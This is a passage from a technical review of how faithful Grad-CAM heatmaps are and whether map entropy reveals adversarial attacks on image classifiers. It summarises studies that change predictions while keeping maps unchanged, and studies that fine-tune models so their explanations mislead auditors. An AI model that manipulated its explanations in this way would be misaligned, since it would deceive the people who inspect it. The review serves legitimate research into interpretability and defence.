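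The guarantee also requires the explained layer to feed the pooling directly. EfficientNet ends in pooling and a linear layer, but it applies a nonlinear function between its last convolution and the pooling, so the gradient at that convolution's output can vary from cell to cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used this output, which is why their two methods could score differently on the brain scans. Maps from earlier layers also lack the guarantee.

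In a network where the equivalence holds, the gradients are fixed weights, so an attack can change the map for a given class only by changing the activations. In VGG-16, an attack can also change the gradients, and the map may change because averaging them discards different information than before.

Even an exact map omits the cells that lowered the logit, because ReLU sets them to zero. An attack could therefore reduce the true class's logit by making those cells more negative, without changing the visible map or its entropy.

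The prediction also depends on differences between logits, while the map is computed for only one logit. A patch of fur may raise the logits of several dog breeds equally, so that it is bright in the map for each breed although it does not help the model choose between them. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods in Grad-CAM's family produce nearly identical maps for different classes. The effect on entropy is unpredictable, because the shared features may cover more or less of the image than the features that separate the classes.

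### Highlights in places that cannot affect the output

A stricter test uses a network that cannot access part of the picture, so any highlight there must be wrong. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this with a variant of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells. They held the weights from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

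The team then made two sets of 100 pictures with two animals of the same kind, one in the upper part and one in the blocked strip. One set combined pieces of real photographs, and an image generator produced the other. For an enlarged map $\Lambda$, they measured

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{blocked strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the first set and 0.216 on the second. These figures are not shares of the brightness. A completely uniform map would score 0.49, although only 24% of its brightness lies in the strip. Grad-CAM therefore put less in the strip than a uniform map would, but the correct value is 0. Six of the seven other methods in the comparison also highlighted the strip. HiResCAM scored 0, because the gradients of the blocked cells are zero.

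Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network with random, untrained weights. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer with no connection to the lower half of the pooled output. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at every cell has a lower bound that is positive wherever the patch of image under the cell is not black and grows with the patch's pixel values. This includes cells in the lower half, because Grad-CAM computes each feature map's weight from gradients in the upper half and multiplies it by the map's activations everywhere.

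The theorem is about an average over random weights, so it does not show that every blocked cell lights up in every network. With random weights, the sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average is positive because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The experiment on the trained network is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same error with a different test. They arranged four pictures in a 2 × 2 grid and gave each its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes the logits. Only the top left picture could influence the top left head. When the bottom right picture showed the same class as the top left one, Grad-CAM highlighted both. Methods that multiply gradients and activations without averaging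 highlighted only the top left picture.

Rao and colleagues tested ResNet-152 as well as VGG-19. An ordinary ResNet pools over the whole picture, so it would use both copies of the object, and a Grad-CAM map that highlighted both would be correct. The separate heads removed this property. Among unmodified networks, the error is a concern mainly for those like VGG-16, whose final layers treat different parts of the picture differently.

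These false highlights usually raise entropy because they put brightness in cells that should be empty. If a map should have four equally bright cells and two more appear in the blocked strip, the entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.58. An identical second copy of a highlight adds exactly 1 bit. Entropy would fall only if the false highlight were compact and bright enough to dominate the map.

### From cells to pixels

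HiResCAM did not falsely highlight any of the blocked strip, but it left the bottom 61% of the picture dark, even though only 24% was out of the model's reach. This happened because each cell depends on far more of the picture than the patch it covers on the displayed map.

The window of pixels that can affect a cell is its receptive field. Each layer makes it wider. If layer $\ell$ applies filters $k_\ell$ cells wide and moves them in steps of $s_\ell$, the width in pixels is

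$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\prod_{m<\ell}s_m, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

where pooling layers count as layers. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer this gives 196 pixels, in a picture 224 pixels wide. On the displayed map, the same cell covers only 16 × 16 pixels.

This explains the size of the blocked strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left five rows of cells connected. These rows cover the top 80 pixel rows on the displayed map, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. A map can therefore show exactly which cells the model used and still be misleading about which pixels it used. For example, a bright cell over the lawn may be responding to the dog beside it.

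Receptive fields affect the entropy of a Grad-CAM map unpredictably. They overlap, so one small detail can brighten several neighbouring cells and make the map wider than the evidence. In VGG-16, an image pixel near the centre can affect about 12 × 12 of the map's 14 × 14 cells, although its influence is usually much weaker on cells further away. But a single bright cell may combine evidence from a large area, which makes the map narrower than the evidence.

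The size of the grid causes a related problem for small objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object must span about two cells in each direction before the brightest point of a map from that layer can reliably fall inside it. For smaller objects, whether the point falls inside depends on how the object lines up with the grid. A small object in the middle of one cell might give a map with 0 bits of entropy, and the same object on the corner of four cells might give one with 2 bits, even though the model used the same thing in both cases.

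### Randomising the network's weights

Some heatmaps look convincing but hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps after each step. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same in these tests, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

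Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights became random, and the maps of networks with shuffled labels were more disconnected. Guided backpropagation failed: its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The method differs from an ordinary backward pass in how it handles ReLU. An ordinary pass blocks the gradient wherever the activation $f$ was zero, and guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient $R$:

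$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Earlier theoretical work that Draelos and Carin cite attributed the failure to this handling of ReLU and to max pooling, which together make the method reconstruct parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the method's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The attack detector by Amirian and colleagues computes local entropy on guided backpropagation maps. If those maps mostly reproduce the input, their entropy mostly reflects the input's texture, including any texture the attack added. The entropy could then change without any change in what the model used. Running the detector on a network with random weights would show how much of its success depends on the trained model.

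How clearly Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends on how one compares the maps. By SSIM, the similarity index that Chakraborty and colleagues used for attacked faces, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did. But *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that when the final layers of its small plant-disease classifier were randomised, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform, which must have raised their entropy close to its maximum.

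According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful. For example, Grad-CAM passes them but still highlights a strip of the picture that the network cannot use.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) questions whether failing a randomisation test proves that a map is unfaithful. Pure noise scores very well on the test, because two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero and therefore a very low structural similarity (SSIM), which the test rewards. Randomisation also changes the model less than it seems to. Features with large activations are likely to dominate the output whatever random weights come after them. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer, and the logits of a ResNet-34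 before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same after randomisation.

When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than three gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass it.

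*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that sanity-check results also depend on the task. Its test pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave maps of these pictures that clearly differed from those of a random network. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it is not evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful.

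### Removing and restoring pixels

Benchmarks of faithfulness usually measure how the model's output changes when the picture is altered. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the probability of the explained class. A low average suggests a faithful map, because the probability should drop sharply once the important pixels are gone. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a high average is better.

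*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared eleven methods on insertion and deletion tests. On ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165; the other ten methods scored between 0.038 and 0.086 on deletion. With a vision transformer, Grad-CAM was again best on insertion and ranked fourth on deletion. On one set of small CT images of organs, it came last on both tests.

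The result may be split because Grad-CAM marks broad, connected regions. Restoring such a region soon makes an object recognisable, but deleting it removes many pixels that matter little before some that matter a lot. The ResNet-50 result also illustrates the gap between cells and pixels. That network's last-layer map accounts for the logit exactly at the level of cells, but it ranked pixels for deletion worse than every other method compared.

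The benefit over a random order can be small. In *AgroVisNet*, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.932 and its variant Grad-CAM++ had 0.925, compared with 0.902 for a random order. Network architecture matters too. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested 90 saved states of three networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. One measure of Grad-CAM's faithfulness showed no consistent trend with accuracy, but explanations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were more faithful than those of VGG-16. This may be partly because ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt pool their last feature maps and VGG-16 does not.

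None of these scores validates map entropy, because deletion and insertion use only the rank order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a map makes the map more concentrated but leaves the order, and therefore the scores, unchanged. For the earlier map with four bright cells on a background of 0.1, squaring lowers the entropy from 4.85 bits to 2.83.

The tests can still show whether compact maps tend to be more faithful, as researchers who treat low entropy as a sign of quality assume. In *DD-CAM* (2026), XGrad-CAM had the least complex maps but did poorly on faithfulness. One of the measures of faithfulness used there, average drop, is how far the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted part of the picture is kept. This measure favours wide maps because they leave more of the picture visible.

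*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) avoids this problem by also reporting deletion and insertion. For its hand-sign recognition network, Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the background. The wider maps scored better on both tests, with 0.081 against 0.110 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.888 against 0.774 on insertion. The researchers attribute this to the network gathering evidence from the whole hand, some of which a map of the fingertips alone leaves out.

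## Can the map and the prediction be changed separately?

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong places even without an attacker. The diagnosis also assumes that the map and the prediction change together, but researchers have changed each without the other. So neither a stable map nor a changed one shows whether an attack has changed the prediction.

### Changing the answer but not the map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack with two goals, a chosen wrong answer and a chosen map. In general terms, it minimises

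$$\ell_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{map}}\big(g(x),\, m\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $t$ the wrong class, $g(x)$ the map for picture $x$, $m$ the map the attacker wants and $x_0$ the clean picture. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two goals. If $m$ is the clean picture's map, the attacker is trying to change the answer without visibly changing the map.

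The team attacked ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network had classified correctly. They tried four kinds of map: the gradient of the class probability with respect to each pixel; CAM; MASK, which searches for a small region whose removal lowers the probability; and RTS, a second network trained to predict such regions. The attack produced the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD.

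The maps also stayed close to the clean ones. After thresholding, their average overlap (IoU) with the clean maps was above 0.5 for all four kinds. On ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 under PGD. The attack's advantage over PGD was smallest for pixel gradients.

The CAM result carries over to Grad-CAM, because the two methods are equivalent on ResNet-50, apart from the final ReLU.

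Each map in this experiment explains the class the model predicted. The clean map therefore shows the evidence for the right answer, and the attacked map shows the evidence for the wrong answer in nearly the same place. The attack does not constrain the map for the true class, which may have changed.

On a network like ResNet-50, the cells of a class's map, before ReLU and rescaling, add up to the class's logit minus a constant. So if the wrong class overtakes the right one, the total of at least one of their maps must have changed. Map entropy can miss this change because it is calculated after dividing by the total.

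For example, suppose the map for "dog" has four cells with the value 2 and the map for "cat" has the value 1 in the same four cells, with zeros elsewhere. Leaving out the constants, the logits are 8 and 4, and the model predicts "dog". An attack then raises the four "cat" cells to 3. The logits are now 8 and 12, so the model predicts "cat", but both maps still have an entropy of 2 bits and highlight the same cells.

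### Choosing an arbitrary map

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the attack could produce maps unrelated to the picture. They used a rectangle or circle at a random position as the target map and a random wrong class as the target class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the average difference per pixel between maps on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of map | Chosen wrong answer | Difference from the clean map | Difference from the random target |
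|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 100% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 99% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

CAM maps were the easiest to control. Another version of the attack used the map of an unrelated picture from a third class as its target, and again produced the wrong answer every time.

The researchers' explanation is that the map describes only part of what the classifier does. With CAM on ResNet-50, the map does account for the whole logit of one class, but it doesn't show how that logit compares with those of other classes or which pixels produced the activation in each cell.

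Each random patch has its own entropy, so an attacker who chooses the patch also roughly chooses the map's entropy. The match is only rough because even a faint background can raise entropy considerably. If the target has 12 bright cells out of 49, its entropy is 3.58 bits. An average error of 0.04 across all 49 cells, with all of it spread evenly over the dark ones, would raise this to about 4.40 bits. An entropy check might therefore detect an attack that looks perfect to the eye, unless the attacker also optimized for entropy.

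With one particular filter, feature squeezing, a detector that smooths the picture and looks for a change in the prediction, still caught about 99% of the map-matching attacks on MASK and RTS. Adding this filter to the attack's objective cut the detection rate to 17% for MASK and 3% for RTS, and the maps still matched the clean ones almost as well as before.

### Changing the map but not the answer

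In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small perturbations that change the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. One version of their attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts the highlight to a region the attacker picks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the third version moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

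The experiments used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. The attacks did not change the predicted label of any picture or significantly affect the model's confidence. The maps came from plain pixel gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference picture. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

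Even when the researchers moved each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in these maps stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, because the scores mostly shifted between nearby pixels.

### Curvature

Curvature explains how a gradient map can change so much while the output hardly moves. A gradient is a slope, and a surface with many tiny ripples can have very different slopes at two nearby points of almost the same height. Take a score with two inputs:

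$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

At $x_2 = 0$, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, so a gradient map gives them equal weight and has an entropy of 1 bit. Increasing $x_2$ by only 0.016 lowers its gradient to 0 and raises the score by 0.01. The map then has all its weight on $x_1$ and an entropy of 0 bits.

For a network, the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, describes this curvature. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

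$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has $H = 0$, so no perturbation can change its gradient map. The simplest model with curvature applies one nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum of the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the importance score of every pixel in this model then changes by the same relative amount:

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

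If $\delta$ moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued they do for the prediction.

This model leaves out changes in the map's shape, which are an important part of the problem. All the scores change by the same factor, so the map and its entropy stay the same once the map is divided by its sum. For the shape to change, a model needs several such terms that respond differently to the perturbation, as real networks have.

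In the simple model, the same perturbation changes both the gradient and the prediction fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions that change each one fastest in a real network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and describe them as orthogonal. An attacker can then change the gradient while hardly changing the prediction, or the reverse.

They do not conclude that the maps are wrong. The network's slope really does differ between the clean picture and the perturbed one, and a gradient map shows it correctly at each. A map can therefore be faithful in this narrow sense and still change when the decision does not.

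### What pooling allows

The curvature argument applies less directly to Grad-CAM. On a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM's gradients are fixed weights, so there is no curvature between the last feature maps and the logit.

But pooling also allows the map to change while the prediction stays the same. The logits depend only on the average of each feature map, not on how the activation is distributed over the cells. Suppose that all the feature maps are active in the same one of 49 cells. If each map's total is instead spread evenly over the same four cells, every average and every logit stays the same, but the Grad-CAM map's entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits. Spreading the totals evenly over all 49 cells raises the entropy to its maximum of 5.61 bits, again without changing the logits.

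This shows that the last layers place no limit on the map's entropy for a given prediction, but not that a small perturbation of the pixels can redistribute activations this precisely. Chakraborty and colleagues provide more direct evidence about Grad-CAM in their face recognition results. At their smallest perturbation budget, the maps had already changed noticeably while accuracy had hardly dropped.

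### Making maps more stable

If curvature makes gradient maps fragile, training a network to have less curvature should make them more robust. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a larger learning rate is enough. The learning rate sets the step size in training, and large steps tend to lead to flatter regions of the loss surface. Assuming, among other things, that training is stable and close to convergence, they prove that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the pixels. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures the strongest curvature, is then expected to be no higher at the larger learning rate.

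They measured sensitivity by searching for the perturbation that turns the map furthest while penalising changes in the model's output. Scores run from 0, which means the map did not turn at all, to about 2. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the larger learning rate lowered ResNet-50's average score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. For a vision transformer, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.07. These scores are for plain gradients. They also tested Grad-CAM and other gradient methods, whose robustness usually correlated with that of plain gradients.

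An earlier remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. When Mehrpanah and colleagues made this change before training, ResNet-50 had a score of 0.10 and an accuracy of 75%. When they made it after training, the score fell to 0.00, meaning the map was perfectly stable, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

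These results also make it harder to compare models. If one network's maps change more under attack than another's, the cause may be a difference in learning rate or activation function, rather than the attack doing more damage.

### Models trained to give misleading maps

Someone who controls the model can change the map separately from the prediction, without altering the picture. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned trained networks, continuing the training for a while with a new objective that added a penalty on the maps to the usual classification loss. One penalty pushed the maps to always highlight the border of the picture, another dimmed the cells that had been brightest, and a third moved the map's centre of mass.

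The table shows how often the fine-tuning changed Grad-CAM maps by more than a set threshold on 10,000 held-out images. Accuracy after fine-tuning is in brackets.

| Goal | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – (72.4%) | – (76.1%) | – (74.4%) |
| Highlight the border | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Dim the brightest cells | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
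| Move the centre | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |

The team also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. When they targeted Grad-CAM, the swap worked for most pictures on ResNet-50 but hardly at all on DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes a network use different regions, such as the border, or mainly changes its maps. They used a DenseNet-121 that they had fine-tuned to dim the brightest cells of its maps. They altered the pictures step by step, starting with the regions that a map ranked highest, and measured how fast the prediction score fell. When they followed the original network's maps, the scores of both networks fell almost identically, which suggests that the fine-tuned network still relied on much the same regions. When they followed the new maps, the score fell more slowly than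 with a random order.

A second kind of map can sometimes expose the manipulation. On ResNet-50, fine-tuning aimed at Grad-CAM altered at most 5.3% of the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This check is not reliable, because fine-tuning aimed at layer-wise relevance propagation also altered 42% to 66% of the Grad-CAM maps.

Piland and colleagues made the manipulation harder to spot by also giving the misleading target map a typical entropy. They used the 28-cell map described earlier, whose bright cells lie around the edge, and tested it on photographs of eyes, where a network has to tell real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other fakes. The network trained with this target was 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for one trained with human markings, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the edges. Comparing only average entropies would not have revealed anything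 unusual.

Softmax makes part of this possible. In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, suppose that someone adds the same number $u_k$ to the weight of feature map $k$ for every class. All the logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change for any picture. But every class's map, before ReLU, gains the same extra term:

$$M^c_{ij} \;\to\; M^c_{ij} + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k u_k A^k_{ij}$$

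Two models that agree on every picture, down to the last digit of every probability, can therefore have different Grad-CAM maps with different entropies.

The remedy that Piland and colleagues propose, DiffGradCAM, removes this extra term. It replaces the logit of class $c$ with its lead over the other classes and otherwise works like Grad-CAM. In the version that they recommend, the lead is measured against the average of the other logits:

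$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c} y^j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Anything that all logits share cancels out. On ordinary ImageNet networks, this version gives almost the same maps as Grad-CAM.

To compare DiffGradCAM with Grad-CAM, the team fine-tuned four networks towards the misleading target and measured the mean squared change in each method's maps. The change was smaller with DiffGradCAM than with Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 (0.046 against 0.102), ResNet-50 (0.057 against 0.232) and Inception v3 (0.040 against 0.255). On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it was slightly larger (0.115 against 0.111), so the fine-tuning there must have altered more than a term common to all logits. A small change means that the map is stable, but a stable map may still not show what the model used.

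### When the attacker chooses the entropy

Some attacks include entropy in their objective. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, a 2026 conference paper by Zheng, Li and Liu, presents A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers whose objective has three terms. One lowers the score of the true class. Another raises the entropy of the self-attention weights, averaged over all layers, heads and tokens. The third changes the heatmap by lowering the relevance of the patches that mattered most for the clean picture and raising that of the rest. The heatmaps come from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, not from Grad-CAM.

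This attack was built to produce high self-attention entropy, so finding it afterwards would not show how attacks work. Zheng and colleagues do not report measured entropies, but they found that the heatmaps before and after the attack were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity near zero.

In the example pictures, an ordinary attack left a noisy, diffuse heatmap, while A-SAGE left a coherent highlight that seemed to justify the wrong answer. A-SAGE tries to scatter the attention inside the model while producing a heatmap that looks focused, so attention entropy and heatmap entropy need separate names.

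The entropy term made the attack more effective, but the attack also worked without it. Perturbations computed on one transformer without the entropy and heatmap terms fooled other transformers 76.0% of the time. Adding only the entropy term raised this to 79.9%, and adding both raised it to 83.0%.

An attack on the attention map alone may lower entropy instead of raising it. A token's attention weights sum to one, and the distribution furthest from the original puts all the weight on the token that had the least, which gives an entropy of 0. An attacker who wants to change the attention as much as possible therefore has a reason to concentrate it.

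Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a related bound: the higher an attention layer's minimum entropy, the less an attack can change its attention weights. With a minimum of zero, an attack can move all the weight from one token to another, while at the maximum possible entropy the weights must all be equal and cannot change. This limit comes from softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, and not from the curvature that governs gradient maps.

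Larger learning rates lower this minimum, so the same training choice that makes gradient maps more stable can make attention maps less stable. When the team replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights need not sum to one, larger learning rates could stabilise the attention maps too, depending on the activation function. The bound also means that an attention map that is nearly uniform on clean pictures may stay stable under attack simply because it has little room to change.

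Attackers can also steer Grad-CAM. *JECA²* (Qian, 2026) attacks vision-language models that judge whether photographs have been edited, and moves the Grad-CAM highlight away from the edited region. The paper treats Grad-CAM as a proxy for the model's focus, not a faithful measurement of it. A defence based on attention entropy reduced the attack's success rate only from 87.2% to 73.5%, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

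### Attacks that ignore the map

The map may still be reliable evidence when the attack is FGSM or PGD, because these attacks only raise the loss and do not target the map or tamper with the model. The PGD results of Zhang and colleagues give this view some support, since the maps changed a lot when the attack was not designed to preserve them. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) likewise gives an example in which an attack designed only for misclassification suppressed the map for the true class.

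Given this reply, the map can still be used as a warning sign under known conditions. If a researcher trusts the model and has measured how PGD changes its maps, a similar change in a new picture's map is some evidence of a similar attack. This holds only while attackers have no reason to care about the map, and they have one once a security system relies on it.

The reply does not justify inferring a changed decision from a changed map, because either can change without the other even when nobody targets the map. Ghorbani and colleagues changed most of the top 1,000 pixels with random noise. DeepFool, which does not target the map, changed every answer in the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues but left many Grad-CAM maps similar. Attacks that do target the map show how large the mismatch can become. Maps can also be disturbed without an attacker. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable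 AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) consider natural corruption of the data alongside adversarial corruption.

How much a changed map says about the decision depends on how often maps change when the answer stays the same. Suppose that an ordinary attack changes the map in 90% of the cases where it succeeds and in 60% of the cases where it fails, and that half of all attacks succeed. A changed map then raises the probability that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 60%:

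$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

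## What does a change in entropy say about internal features?

A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so an attack can change it by changing the activations, the weights, or both. Only a change in the activations is a change in the model's internal features. Inferring disrupted features from a wider map therefore requires knowing whether the activations changed.

### New weights and new activations

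Write $\alpha_k$ and $A^k$ for the weights and feature maps of the clean picture, and $\alpha'_k$ and $A'^k$ for those of the attacked one. Before ReLU, the difference between the two maps is

$$\sum_k \alpha'_k A'^k - \sum_k \alpha_k A^k = \underbrace{\sum_k (\alpha'_k - \alpha_k)\,A^k}_{\text{new class weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \alpha'_k\,(A'^k - A^k)}_{\text{new activations}}$$

If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the Grad-CAM weights for a given class are fixed, so an attack can change that class's map only by changing the feature maps. If the maps explain the predicted class and the attack changes it from "dog" to "cat", the weights for "cat" replace those for "dog", so changes in both the weights and the feature maps affect the result.

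The change in entropy does not split into a weight term and an activation term, because ReLU and division by the sum are applied before entropy is computed. A researcher can still separate the two effects by computing a hybrid map, $\sum_k \alpha'_k A^k$, from the attacked picture's weights and the clean picture's activations. If the hybrid map has the same entropy as the attacked map, the new weights alone are enough to explain the change.

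The choice of gradient matters too. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* uses gradients of probabilities, not logits, which in a network with pooling and a linear layer makes the weights

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w_k^c - \sum_j p_j w_k^j\Big)$$

The weights in the researchers' Grad-CAM maps depend on the probabilities of all the classes, which a successful attack changes. The researchers concluded from these maps that PGD works by manipulating activations inside the network, but some of the distortion they saw in the true class's map may have come from the change in Grad-CAM weights instead.

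### A small change in features and a large change in entropy

Suppose a network's last layer has a "dog" channel and a "cat" channel with 2 × 2 cells each, and each logit is the mean of its channel. On the clean picture, the dog channel has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the cat channel has 0.95 in every cell. The logits are 1 and 0.95, so the model predicts "dog". An attack then adds 0.1 to every cat cell, which raises the cat logit to 1.05 and changes the prediction to "cat".

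| Explained class | Entropy, clean picture | Entropy, attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Cat | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Predicted class | 0 bits (dog) | 2 bits (cat) |

The entropy of the predicted class's map rises from 0 bits, the lowest possible value, to 2 bits, the highest. The dog map is unchanged, and the cat map is only slightly brighter. The hybrid map, which here is the clean picture's cat map, already has an entropy of 2 bits, so the whole increase comes from the predicted class switching from dog to cat.

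The attack hardly moved the features. As a vector of eight activations, they had a length of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4 \times 0.95^2} \approx 4.43$, and the attack shifted them by $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$, or about 4.5% of that length. The cat channel was just as evenly active before the attack, but someone who saw only the two predicted-class maps might think that the attack had scattered a compact representation of a dog.

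The two classes were almost tied in this example, so a small change in the features was enough to switch the prediction. An attack on a confident prediction has to change the features more, but the change in entropy of the predicted class's map still combines the attack's effect on the features with the difference between the two classes' maps.

### A large change in features and no change in entropy

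Now suppose a "fur" channel and an "ears" channel have the same weight for "dog". On the clean picture, the fur channel has a 4 in the top left cell, and all other activations are zero. If an attack moves the 4 to the same cell of the ears channel, the dog map, its entropy and the dog logit stay the same, but the features move by $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, which is 141% of their original length.

Features can change in many ways without changing the Grad-CAM map. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and the map for one class is a single weighted sum of the 2,048 activations at each cell. The activations at each cell can therefore change in 2,047 independent directions without affecting the map. Even the maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes together would cover at most 1,000 of the 2,048 directions. A small perturbation of the pixels may not be able to produce all of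 these changes, but an unchanged map is no evidence that the features stayed the same.

### How far the features moved, and where to

Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the features themselves. The simplest way is to run both pictures through the network and compare the activations $h_l$ at each layer $l$:

$$d_l = \frac{\lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

Comparing the model's activations on the clean and attacked images layer by layer shows the depth at which the effect of the perturbation grows. The comparison needs a baseline, such as random noise of the same size, because any change to the pixels changes the activations somewhat.

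Distance alone does not show whether the movement affects the answer. In the example with the dog and cat channels, 4.5% was enough because all of it went towards "cat". Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, therefore also measured direction. They took the shift $\Delta h$ in the layer before the output and multiplied it by each class's weight vector:

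$$\Delta y^c = w_c^\top \Delta h$$

If the output layer is linear, this is exactly how much the attack changed the logit of class $c$. It separates the part of the movement that affects the answer from the rest. The team also found effects on classes unrelated to the attacker's goal. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from truck to car also favoured "ship" and suppressed "horse".

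### Which features changed

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept, such as "striped", from a layer's activations. If the probe's score for "striped" rises on the attacked picture, the researcher learns something about what changed, which a distance cannot show. But the researcher has to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the probe may respond to something that tends to occur with stripes rather than to the stripes themselves. The model also may not use a concept that a probe can find.

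A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list. Training minimises

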